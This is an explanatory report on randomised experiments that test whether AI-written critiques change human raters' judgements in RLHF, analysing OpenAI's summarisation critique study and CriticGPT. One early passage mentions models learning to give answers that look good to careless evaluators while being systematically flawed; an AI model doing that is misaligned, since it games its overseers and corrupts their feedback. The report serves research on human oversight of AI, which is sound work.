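# Experiments that randomise whether human preference raters see an AI-written critique

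## What the experiment is and what it estimates

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' answers, and use the judgements to train and evaluate the systems. Some developers also have a language model write a critique describing an answer's supposed flaws, and show it to the person judging the answer. Whether or not the critique is right, it can change that person's judgement. To measure this effect, an experimenter randomly chooses which people see the critique and compares their ratings with everyone else's. Papers call the people who rate labelers, contractors, annotators or participants, but this report calls them all "raters". An "item" is what they judge, either one answer or a pair of answers to the same prompt.

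*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a programming task that can serve as an example. The user wants a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer, A, checks whether the file's absolute path starts with the name of the safe directory. Suppose a second answer, B, first resolves any symbolic links (files that point to another location) and then compares the two paths folder by folder. B is longer and harder to read. A rater has to say which answer is better, and a rater in a hurry may well pick A.

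OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, flagged A's check as insecure because a user could get round it with a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name. The objection is sound. The path of a file in "/safedir_old" also begins with "/safedir", so A would hand that file over. CriticGPT also recommended a standard Python function that compares whole folder names. That fixes the problem with similar names but not the one with symbolic links, because the function only compares text. The critique is good but its remedy is incomplete, so a rater who reads it before choosing has to decide how far to trust it.

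The rater's choice feeds into training through a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and fit a second model to them, which outputs a number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the AI system to produce answers that earn high reward, so errors in the choices pass into the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on the screen and may still be incorrect.

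Critiques are meant to reduce such errors. McAleese and colleagues expected models to improve until even seasoned experts could not reliably assess their output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried about a related problem, that models would learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but are systematically flawed. Their case for critiques openly assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. This is plausible for the path check, because a rater can confirm in a minute that "/safedir_old" slips through but would need experience to think of it unprompted. But critic models also invent bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

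### Three ways of arranging who sees a critique

Take a developer with 200 raters and 50 items, each with a critique ready.

In **assignment by rater**, the developer flips a coin once for each rater. About 100 raters then see a critique with every item they judge, and the others never see one. Economists and psychologists call this a between-subject design.

In **assignment by judgement**, the developer flips the coin separately for each pair of rater and item. Each rater judges every item once, seeing critiques on about 25 items and none on the rest. On any single item, different people still see the critique and go without it, so the comparison looks the same as before. But by the thirtieth item a typical rater has read about fifteen critiques, and these may affect how they judge items without one. This carryover can shrink the measured gap, for example if someone who has just learned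 about "/safedir_old" starts testing path checks on items that come without a critique. It can also widen the gap, if raters who get used to help become careless when it is missing.

In **re-rating**, the rater judges an item, then reads the critique and judges the same item again. The developer can compare the two ratings without random assignment and needs far fewer people. The label "within-subject" fits both re-rating and assignment by judgement, because in both the same person works with and without critiques. Readers can tell which one a paper means by checking whether raters judge the same item twice.

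### Four possible ratings and three effects

Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes, a framework that List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, traces back to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923 on crop yields. A potential outcome is the result that would occur under a particular treatment, whether or not anyone ever applies that treatment. For one rater and one item there are four that matter:

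- Y(0), the rating without a critique
- Y(c), the rating with the critique in view from the start
- Y(0→c), the second rating of a rater who first rated without the critique and then read it
- Y(0→0), the second rating of a rater who took a second look and still had no critique

Let the rating be 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 if the rater prefers B, so that the average is the share of ratings that prefer A. The definitions also work for a score from 1 to 7. No rater can supply both Y(0) and Y(c) for the same item. A rater who saw the critique from the start cannot then judge without it, and one who first judged without it can only supply Y(0→c) afterwards. List calls this a missing-data problem. The experiment therefore compares averages instead of estimating the effect on each individual.

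Suppose 60% of raters prefer A without the critique, 45% prefer A with the critique in view from the start, and 52% prefer A on re-rating. Writing E for the average over raters and items, the three effects are:

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure effect | E[Y(c) − Y(0)] | 45 − 60 = −15 points |
| Updating effect | E[Y(0→c) − Y(0)] | 52 − 60 = −8 points |
| First-rating effect | E[Y(0→c) − Y(c)] | 52 − 45 = +7 points |

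The updating effect is the sum of the other two, because Y(c) cancels. Re-rating therefore recovers the exposure effect only when the first-rating effect is zero, meaning that having already committed to an answer doesn't change how a rater responds to the critique. The first-rating effect could go in either direction, because a rater may stick to the first choice to avoid looking inconsistent, or may understand the critique better after struggling with the item alone. The later discussion of re-rating covers the evidence on which of these happens.

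The fourth outcome, Y(0→0), separates the critique from the second look. If 58% prefer A after simply looking again, then two of the eight points in the updating effect come from the second look, and the critique accounts for the other six:

E[Y(0→c) − Y(0)] = E[Y(0→c) − Y(0→0)] + E[Y(0→0) − Y(0)]

If everyone in a re-rating study reads the critique before the second rating, the study measures only the eight points, so it cannot make this split.

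These distinctions can change what a reward model learns. If developers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to this one pair, a 60% share for A would give A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, since ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. With the critique in view from the start, the gap is −0.20, so training would favour B. With re-rating, 52% still prefer A and the gap is +0.08, so training would still favour A, but less strongly. A developer who plans to show raters the critique alongside the item needs the exposure effect, while one whose raters will commit to a choice before reading the critique needs the updating effect.

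### What must hold for the comparison to work

The simplest estimate of the exposure effect is the average rating in the group with critiques minus the average in the group without. It can be wrong if the groups differ for some other reason. Following List's algebra, the difference between the groups splits into two parts:

E[Y(c) | shown] − E[Y(0) | not shown] = E[Y(c) − Y(0) | shown] + (E[Y(0) | shown] − E[Y(0) | not shown])

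The part in brackets is selection bias, which is how far the two groups would have differed even if nobody had seen a critique. For example, a developer might put the critique behind a button, which the more careful half of the raters click. Without the critique, 50% of these raters would prefer A, and with it 35% do. Among the other raters, seeing the critique would lower support for A from 70% to 55%. The critique's effect is a drop of 15 points in both halves, but the developer compares 35% among those who clicked with 70% among those who didn't, and reports a drop of 35 points. The extra 20 points are selection bias. **Random assignment** removes it, because a coin flip doesn't depend on how careful a rater is. It also makes the effect among those who saw the critique equal, on average, to the effect among all raters.

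Randomisation keeps the two groups comparable only as long as the raters stay. Critiques take time to read, and if impatient raters quit more often in the group that sees them, the remaining raters in the two groups will no longer be comparable. A smaller problem is that some raters will skip the critique. They still count as exposed, because exposure means being shown the critique, so the experiment estimates the effect of showing critiques rather than of reading them. This is often the useful estimate for developers, who can choose to show a critique but can't make raters read it.

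The comparison also requires **no leakage between raters**, meaning that one rater's outcome must not depend on what another rater saw. Raters who work for the same vendor may share a chat channel, and if someone mentions the "/safedir_old" trick there, a rater in the group without critiques has in effect read one. This makes the two groups more alike and usually shrinks the measured effect. Meetings where raters settle disagreements cause the same problem if they happen before the experimenter records the ratings.

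Finally, the experiment needs **a fixed way of producing critiques**. Y(c) refers to one treatment, so if c changes halfway through, early and late raters receive different treatments. McAleese and colleagues replaced the critic available to their contractors twice while collecting data. This did no harm because they were gathering training data at that stage, but in a long exposure experiment it would mix the effects of different critics. The experimenter can either show every rater the same text for a given item or sample a new critique each time from an unchanged model with unchanged instructions. The first option estimates the effect of those particular critiques, while the second estimates the critic's average effect, which is broader but generally noisier.

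Re-rating also requires three further assumptions, which List gives for designs that measure the same person twice. Everyone must stay for both measurements, outcomes must not drift with time, and the effect of an earlier condition must not persist into a later one. In the notation for critiques, a second look alone must change nothing, so that Y(0→0) = Y(0), and having rated earlier must not affect the rating given after reading the critique, so that Y(0→c) = Y(c). The updating effect is well defined without the second equation, but it can be read as an exposure effect only if that equation holds. List considers persistence the hardest of the three to rule out, especially when people can see what the experimenter is changing. Raters who have just given an answer can hardly miss the change when they receive a list of the answer's flaws and a request to answer again, and some will guess that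 the experimenter wants them to change their answer.

Under assignment by judgement, nobody rates an item twice, so no earlier rating of the same item can influence the result, but the no-persistence assumption must still hold from one item to the next. Whether violations matter varies from case to case. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) reviewed experiments in economics and psychology and found that between-subject and within-subject versions sometimes give different results.

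### How many raters changed their minds

The exposure effect in the example is −15 points, but this does not show that the critique moved 15% of the raters from A to B. Each rater in a separate-groups design gives a single rating, so "moved" can only mean that a rater would have chosen A without the critique and B with it. The data are compatible with a wide range of values for the share of such raters.

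Sort the raters into four kinds by their pair of potential outcomes. Some would choose A with or without the critique; call their share t. Some would choose A without it and B with it, some the reverse, and some B in both cases. The experiment fixes two totals. Everyone who chooses A without the critique is either in the always-A share or in the A-to-B share, and those two must add up to 60%. Everyone who chooses A with the critique is either always-A or B-to-A, and those must add up to 45%. Since the four shares sum to 100%, everything follows from t:

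- A to B: 60% − t
- B to A: 45% − t
- B in both cases: t − 5%

No share can be negative, so t must be at least 5% (from the last line) and at most 45% (from the middle line). Within those limits, the share of raters who move from A to B is between 15% and 55% (from the first line), and the share who move from B to A is between 0% and 40% (from the middle line). The experiment measures only the difference between these two shares, which is 15 percentage points whatever t is.

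| Value of t | A in both cases | A to B | B to A | B in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 45% | 15% | 0% | 40% |
| Independent outcomes | 27% | 33% | 18% | 22% |
| Smallest possible | 5% | 55% | 40% | 0% |

All three rows would produce the same data. In general, if p0 is the share choosing A without the critique and p1 the share choosing A with it, the A-to-B flow is at least the larger of p0 − p1 and 0, and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that no tighter range is possible from such data, and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) likewise finds these limits sharp when treatment and outcome are both binary. Adding raters makes the 60% and 45% estimates more precise but does not narrow the range. Kallus found that the range shrinks to a single value only in degenerate cases, such as when every rater who sees the critique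 chooses B, because then everyone who would have chosen A without it must have switched.

The bottom row of the table is hard to believe, though, because it requires every rater who would choose B without the critique to switch to A after reading a criticism of A. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that such limits are correct but are reached only in extreme situations. It proposes adding a mild assumption about the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. If raters who lean towards A without the critique do not lean away from it with the critique, the correlation is zero or positive, and t must be at least 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%. The A-to-B flow then lies between 15% and 33%, and the B-to-A flow between 0% and 18%. The assumption seems reasonable for raters, since someone who values short code will probably value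 it with a critique on the screen too, but an experiment with separate groups cannot test it.

Knowing something about the raters beforehand can also narrow the range. Suppose half of them have security experience. In that half, support for A falls from 60% to 10%. In the other half it rises from 60% to 80%, perhaps because these raters take an obscure security point as a sign that the critic found nothing worse. The overall figures are still 60% and 45%. Applying the limits within each half and averaging gives an A-to-B flow of 25% to 40% and a B-to-A flow of 10% to 25%. The second range no longer includes zero, so the critique must have moved at least a tenth of the raters towards the answer it criticised.

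Observing each person in both conditions can show how many people respond to a treatment, provided the first observation doesn't affect the second. List gives the example of sports-card dealers who each bargained with a male buyer and a female buyer within a few hours. Of six dealers, three quoted the woman a higher price, two quoted both buyers the same price and one quoted her a lower price. This comparison works because a dealer has no reason to connect two customers on a busy day. A rater who re-rates an item, however, knows that it is the same item. Re-rating shows how many people switched, but it compares Y(0) with Y(0→c), the answer given with the critique when a first answer is already on record. Some of those people would have switched on a second look without any critique, particularly if they had been close to indifferent.

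The individual flows matter little for fitting the reward model. It is trained only on the ratings people gave, so the 45% is enough. The flows matter for learning whether critiques mislead some raters while helping the rest.

### Changed ratings and better ratings

The exposure effect measures how ratings changed. Judging whether they improved also requires a reference answer, which is knowledge from outside the experiment about which answer is better. In the path example, B is better because the task required the function to refuse outside files and A doesn't. The fall in A's share from 60% to 45% is therefore a rise in accuracy from 40% to 55%. If the critic had invented the bug and A were the better answer, the same ratings would mean that accuracy fell from 60% to 45%.

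Averages over many items can hide this completely. Suppose the critiques attack answer A on 100 items, and the flaw they point to is real on half the items and invented on the other half. If support for A falls from 60% to 45% in both halves, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points where the flaw is real and falls by 15 where it is invented, so overall accuracy does not change. An experimenter with no reference answers would see a large, consistent effect on ratings and might mistake it for an improvement in accuracy.

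Reference answers are expensive, and researchers have found different ways to get them. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and record them, so the researchers knew of at least one real flaw in each altered answer. This gives strong evidence on whether a reviewer catches that bug, but weaker evidence on which of two whole answers is better, since the other answer may have faults that nobody planted. Reference answers are easier to get for factual claims, because one can look the claims up. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts and found that it improved their accuracy. But showing the AI's label, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance, meaning that people followed the assistant when it was wrong. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.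 The researchers could measure over-reliance, and not just how often people followed the assistant, because they knew which claims were true.

A reference answer does not remove the uncertainty about individuals. If B is the right answer, the B-to-A flow is the share of raters whom the critique turned from right to wrong, and that share could still be anywhere from 0% to 40%, or from 0% to 18% with the extra assumption about correlation. A 15-point gain in accuracy could therefore come from a critique that misled nobody or from one that misled a fair number of raters but corrected more.

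When no reference answer exists, agreement between raters is a poor substitute for accuracy, because agreement can rise as accuracy falls. If A is the correct answer and 60% of raters prefer it, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time. If all the raters then see the same persuasive but false critique and support for A drops to 10%, two raters agree 82% of the time, mostly on the wrong answer.

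## OpenAI's 2022 summarisation study: six raters per summary, one in each condition

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind at OpenAI in 2022, on summaries rather than code. The raters, contractors paid by the hour, judged short answers to questions about a long text, such as what happened to a character called Yafa in the winter of 1990. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. For this experiment the team chose texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words because they expected critiques to help more with longer texts.

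Raters had to list as many different flaws in the answer as they could, grade each one from minor to critical, and score the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. The team set no time limit but told raters to read only as much of the text as they needed.

### Six conditions for every question

Each question had three answers. OpenAI's model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and then a misleading one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to notice. In one story, for example, soldiers come to take away Yafa's father. The honest answer got this right, the misleading one replaced her father with her mother, and the model wrote only that Yafa feared the soldiers would take her candy. Two raters judged each answer, one with critiques and one without, so each question had six conditions with one rater in each.

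For the assisted raters, a critic model wrote eight critiques of the answer. The team removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the model's helpfulness scores, highest first, and displayed the scores. A rater could press a "use" button to copy a critique into the list of flaws and then edit it. The experiment therefore estimates the combined effect of the critiques and this interface. The button alone might increase the number of reported flaws, because pressing it is quicker than writing out a flaw.

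The team reassigned a task if the rater had seen its text before. Otherwise, someone who had read the honest answer about Yafa would have spotted the switched parent at once. The rule also meant that nobody rated an item twice, so the comparison estimates the effect of seeing a critique.

Fixing the assignment within each question has a statistical advantage. Had the team flipped a coin for every rater, some of the hardest questions would by chance have gone mostly to assisted raters. Here every answer i has exactly one rating of each kind, and the estimate is the average over n answers of the differences between them:

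(1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(c) − Yᵢ(0)]

An answer's general quality affects both terms of each difference, so it cancels out. Statisticians call this blocking. It does not balance the raters, though. Each difference compares two people, one of whom may be stricter, and this averages out only if chance decides which of them gets the critiques. Saunders and colleagues do not say how they assigned the raters, but they probably did so at random. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), refers to a "control group", and Leike, one of the paper's authors, presents the method as a randomised trial in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023).

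Saunders and colleagues also do not describe keeping each rater in one condition. If the same rater saw critiques on some questions but not others, the condition was assigned per judgement, and reading critiques could have affected the rater's later unassisted judgements. Many of the critiques pointed out omissions, so a rater who had read dozens of them might have started checking for omissions when working alone.

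Some raters may have had this habit before the experiment. The same pool of contractors had supplied the critic's training data, which included judging 8 to 16 AI critiques for each answer. Even if each rater had been assigned to only one condition, the control group might still have included people who had already seen the critic's work.

It's unclear how much this matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in, and the AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how they handled the next seven. That is mildly reassuring, but everyone in that comparison had AI help throughout, so it doesn't show what happens when people have help only some of the time.

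### What changed when raters saw critiques

| Outcome | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers with at least one reported flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean score of model answers (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Reported flaws judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Flaws both valid and novel, per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

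The figures after ± are one standard error, and the last four rows come from the check with misleading answers.

Assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters and took only slightly longer. Most of these flaws came from the critiques, and the raters edited 15.3% of the critiques they used. They used about as many critiques as unassisted raters found flaws, so they wrote up roughly half as many flaws in their own words, either because they searched less or because the critic had already listed what they would have found.

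In an earlier test, the number of flaws raters reported per answer also rose with the number of critiques they saw, from 0.74 without help to 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

The fall in the mean score, from 5.6 to 4.9, may add little information beyond the rise in the share of answers with a reported flaw, from 54% to 78%. When OpenAI collected critiques for training, raters had to report at least one flaw if they gave a score below 7. If the same rule applied in the experiment, every answer without a reported flaw scored exactly 7. The other answers must then have averaged about 4.4 without critiques, because 0.46 × 7 + 0.54 × 4.4 ≈ 5.6, and about 4.3 with them. Since these two averages are so close, almost all of the overall fall would come from raters reporting flaws in more answers.

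Two of the honest, human-written answers that Saunders and colleagues print show that such a loss can mean different things. In the first, the summary had the narrator looking for his missing coworker Mike "at the court", although the story takes place on a golf course. The unassisted rater found nothing wrong and gave 7. The assisted rater adopted a critique that pointed out the mistake and gave 5. In the second, a one-sentence summary correctly described asynchronous programming as one of the ways Python runs several tasks at once. The unassisted rater again gave 7, and the assisted rater gave 5 after adopting a critique that asked for a fuller definition. The first critique identified a real error and the second may only have been a request for a longer answer, but both cases count equally in a tally of answers with at least one reported flaw.

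### Finding flaws or going along with the critic

A rater who presses "use" on the top critique every time without checking it reports more flaws and gives lower scores, just like a rater who reads more carefully because of the critiques. Accepting suggestions unchecked is known as acquiescence. Saunders and colleagues recognised that their main results could not rule it out, because a false critique of a good answer affects the data in the same way as a true critique of a bad one.

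The contractor who wrote each misleading answer also recorded the planted flaw, usually just one, and later checked whether the raters had found it. Assisted raters found it 45% of the time and unassisted raters 27%. If the two percentages are independent, the difference of 18 points has a standard error of about 7, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. This is fairly good evidence that critiques helped raters find the flaws, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

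The hit rate could also have risen because raters accepted whatever the critic wrote. If the critic had mentioned the planted flaw in 45% of the misleading answers, raters who accepted everything would also have scored 45%. The same contractors therefore judged whether the other reported flaws were valid, and found that 71% were valid with critiques and 73% without. Accepting critiques indiscriminately should have lowered that share, because Saunders and colleagues had found in a separate test that the critic's critiques were helpful substantially less often than human ones. The raters were therefore probably filtering the critiques. The critic may have done part of the filtering by ranking its own critiques, but in the printed examples raters also adopted critiques that it had scored as low as 0.04 out of 1.

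Assisted raters reported more invalid flaws per answer, even though the share of flaws that were invalid stayed about the same. If 0.62 valid flaws per answer were 73% of the flaws reported, unassisted raters also reported about 0.23 invalid ones. The same calculation gives about 0.39 for assisted raters, so critiques added about one invalid flaw for every two valid ones. If someone checks each flaw afterwards, the invalid ones only waste time, but if the developer uses the list directly to lower an answer's score, they penalise good answers.

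The validity figures also depend on the judgement of the contractors who wrote the misleading answers. Saunders and colleagues do not say whether these contractors knew which flaws came from assisted raters. The contractors might have guessed, since most of the adopted critiques kept the model's wording.

A later paper, *Bias in the Loop*, separates the two kinds of error more directly into undercorrection (leaving a wrong AI entry in place) and overcorrection (changing a right one). People with more negative attitudes towards AI overcorrected more, but they were more accurate overall because they left fewer of the AI's errors in place. However, over half of the participants skipped the survey on attitudes, and the study did not randomise attitudes.

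Saunders and colleagues could also separate better judgement from mere agreement with the critiques, because many misleading answers were near-copies of the honest ones. In one pair, about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, the contractor changed "police service" to "judges" and left the rest almost unchanged. If critiques help raters tell good answers from bad, showing them should widen the gap in scores between the honest and misleading versions. If raters merely go along with the critiques, both scores should fall and the gap need not widen.

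In the ten questions that the paper prints in full, the average gap is 1.9 points without critiques and 1.7 with them. This sample is tiny and very noisy, and it includes only questions where every assisted rater had used a critique. For example, the assisted rater who judged the misleading answer about Yafa caught the planted flaw, marked it as critical and then gave the answer 7 out of 7, presumably by mistake. If that score had been 1, the assisted gap would have been 2.3.

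The choice of planted flaws also matters. Leike conceded to an audience member that contractors may introduce flaws that are not difficult to find. In two of the ten printed questions, the misleading answer read "No answer", even though the text covered the topic. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warned that it is hard to make planted flaws natural. The 18-point improvement applies to the kinds of flaw contractors thought of, and a model's own errors may be easier or harder for a critic to catch.

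### The comparison experiment that OpenAI dropped

Before settling on lists of flaws, the team tried a task closer to preference data, in which raters compared answers with or without critiques. The team measured how often a single rater agreed with an ensemble of five unassisted raters. Human-written critiques improved agreement by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise. Comparisons became faster, but the set-up needed much more labelling to show an effect, and the team abandoned it.

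The result for human-written critiques shows that the experiment could detect the effect of a good critique. The weak result for the model's critiques therefore probably means that they helped less than the human ones, though they may still have had some effect. A commentary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, is also titled *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*. Its author, who had previously worked with the OpenAI team, wrote that the speed and accuracy of people's evaluations were in some sense the clearest test, but that the effects were small and a clear signal would take "a huge amount of human time".

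Comparisons are an inefficient way to detect an effect because each one yields little information. Saunders and colleagues note that a rater may spend several minutes on a comparison and produce a single bit of information, and that two raters agreed only about 75% of the time. The later section on sample sizes calculates how this noise affects the number of comparisons needed.

A critique can change scores without changing preferences. If critiques lowered every answer's score by 0.7 points, the average drop for the model's answers, raters would still rank any two answers in the same order, and a reward model fitted to their choices would be the same. The fall from 5.6 to 4.9 therefore doesn't show whether critiques would change the preference data.

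The reference used to measure accuracy was also a problem. A majority of five raters is more reliable than one rater if their mistakes are independent, but not if most of them miss the same thing. Suppose one of two answers contains a subtle flaw, and raters choose the right answer only if they find it. If they find it as often as in the planted-flaw test, 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them, a majority of five unassisted raters will be right only about 13% of the time. An unassisted rater would agree with that majority in 67% of cases and an assisted rater in 54%, so critiques would raise true accuracy by 18 points but lower measured accuracy by 13. Most real comparisons are easier than this, so the effect on OpenAI's experiment was probably much smaller. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge the general danger when they write that human judgements are especially problematic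 as a reference if raters miss flaws in systematic ways.

The team turned to lists of flaws partly because it expected an effect to be easiest to measure there. That was sensible for finding out whether critiques could help at all. But the number of reported flaws is the outcome that critiques can most easily inflate, since each critique gives the rater a flaw to list. A developer who plans to train on preferences should therefore measure choices between answers, even though this takes more raters, and should compare those choices with a reference that doesn't come from unassisted opinion.

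Planted flaws can supply that reference. But if raters see an answer next to its altered copy, the changed words stand out and the task becomes too easy, as Leike pointed out in the 2023 talk. The developer can instead pair the altered answer with a different answer to the same question, but then has to make sure that the other answer is better. Alternatively, each rater can score either the original or the altered copy without seeing the other. This makes the reference more reliable, but the developer has to infer preferences from the scores.

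## CriticGPT: what its comparisons do and do not show

Two years after the summarisation study, OpenAI tested critiques of code, where people can more easily settle whether a claimed flaw is real. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, and in June 2024 published three experiments relevant to raters. In the first, contractors wrote code reviews with or without CriticGPT's help. In the second, they rechecked answers that earlier raters had called flawless, and in the third, they picked the working program from a pair. The critiques seemed to help in the first two experiments but did not help significantly in the third, which is the closest to preference rating.

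### Training a critic on planted bugs

The team used the bugs that contractors planted in code written by ChatGPT for both training and testing. In one example, a function that should return n separate empty lists returns the same list n times, so changing one changes them all. The contractors had to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT on those rankings with RLHF.

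The finished system also samples 28 critiques of an answer and picks the one with the highest total of predicted quality plus a bonus for each comment. With a bigger bonus, it catches more real bugs but also reports more invented ones and more nitpicks (trivial complaints). McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would help raters most.

The team tested the critic on two sets of answers, one with bugs that contractors had planted and one with ChatGPT's own bugs. An earlier rater had given each answer in the second set a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These natural bugs were less severe and easier to spot, as one would expect of bugs that somebody had already caught.

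### What the 60% refers to

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. Some reviews began with an empty form, and others with a form containing the critic's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then compared four reviews of the same code side by side. They had a description of the known bug but did not know who or what had written each review.

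On the natural bugs, the judges preferred assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 58.0 to 62.8, which is narrower than the usual 95% interval. A 69% interval extends about 1.015 standard errors on each side, so the standard error is 2.4 / 1.015 ≈ 2.36 points. The 95% interval is therefore approximately

60.4 ± 1.96 × 2.36, or 55.8% to 65.0%.

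About 430 independent comparisons without ties would give this precision. The interval excludes 50%, so the judges' preference was probably real, but the interval may be too narrow. The team calculated it by bootstrap (resampling the data many times) but does not say whether it resampled comparisons or contractors. If a few contractors wrote many of the reviews, resampling single comparisons would understate the uncertainty.

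A larger problem is that McAleese and colleagues do not say how they decided which contractors got help. They may have assigned it at random, but they may also have collected the assisted reviews later, or had the same contractors work both with and without help. If more experienced contractors wrote more of the assisted reviews, their skill would look like an effect of the critic. Hiding the source of each review from the judges does not prevent this. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised between-subject trial would give.

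OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), opens with the claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". It later explains that a second trainer preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time, so the figure measures preference rather than how often people judged code correctly. If help made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

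It is also unclear how much the contractors contributed to the 60.4%, because CriticGPT's own reviews, with no human involved, beat unassisted human reviews 62.8% of the time. A contractor who submitted the critic's comments untouched would therefore have done about as well as the assisted contractors. The human contribution is clearer in the errors, since assisted reviews had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, though more than reviews by people working alone.

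A better review may also leave the rating unchanged. For example, one reviewer may write only that the path check that "/safedir_old" defeats looks insecure, while another explains how to get round it. Judges would prefer the second review, but both reviewers would choose answer B over answer A, so the reward model would learn the same thing from each. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data and so to better models. They acknowledge that the ideal test, which was too expensive, would train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them.

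Every answer in the test had a known flaw, so the comparison cannot show how often critiques would turn raters against a good answer. This matters because many answers in ordinary rating work have no serious flaw.

### Starting from a review that is already written

On the path example, besides the comment about symbolic links and similar directory names, CriticGPT's review criticised the code for opening the file only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing, and for printing an error message that might reveal sensitive details. It said that all these issues "must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated the severity of the additional issues. A contractor who started from this review would have one important comment to keep and several to tone down or delete.

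Pre-filled text changes several things at once. It gives the contractor information about possible bugs and saves the work of describing them. It also makes the critic's opinion the default, since a comment stays unless the contractor removes it. The saved work could matter a lot, because unassisted contractors made fewer comments, and McAleese and colleagues put short reviews first among the reasons why people caught fewer bugs than the models. Assisted reviews may therefore have done better partly because they contained more text, even if the contractors understood the code no better. Contractors did often delete the critic's comments, but they added their own less often.

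*Bias in the Loop*, the study of emissions tables, shows that the effort of disagreeing can change judgements even when the AI's text stays the same. When people had to supply a correction for every AI entry they marked as wrong, they left more of the AI's errors in place but also changed fewer correct entries.

Pre-filled comments may also lead reviewers to search less widely for bugs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs containing planted problems. The developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or a review listing every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase them so that they could pass as automatically generated.

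| | No review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

ChatGPT's reviews already included 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them added few of their own. These developers' lists were longer but contained mostly minor issues. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the pre-filled reviews saved time.

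The equal medians of 50% do not rule out an effect in either direction. In the researchers' regression, the odds of finding a planted problem with ChatGPT's review were 1.0 times the odds without it, but the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.0. Tufano and colleagues say the study may have been too small. The experiment was also not a clean comparison of separate groups. The researchers planned for each developer to work once in each condition, on a different program each time, and they describe no random allocation. Some developers dropped out, and the team selected 72 of the 96 completed reviews so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

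If reviewers do focus on the issues the critic raises, the issues it misses matter more. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 proposed code changes and found that ChatGPT matched only 10% of the human comments. About 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful, so it could add to a human review but was a poor substitute for one.

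An experimenter could separate the effect of seeing a critique from the effect of starting a review from its text by randomly assigning raters to three groups. One group would get no critique, another would see it in a read-only panel beside an empty review form, and the third would find it already in the form. The difference between the first two groups is the first effect, and the difference between the last two is the second. The read-only version is the relevant one for preference ratings, because a rater who only chooses A or B has no review to fill in.

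### The answers that had passed as flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, using answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Where CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

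The difference of 18 points mixes the effect of seeing a critique with the effect of selecting the answers. The contractors with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged, and these were probably already worse than average.

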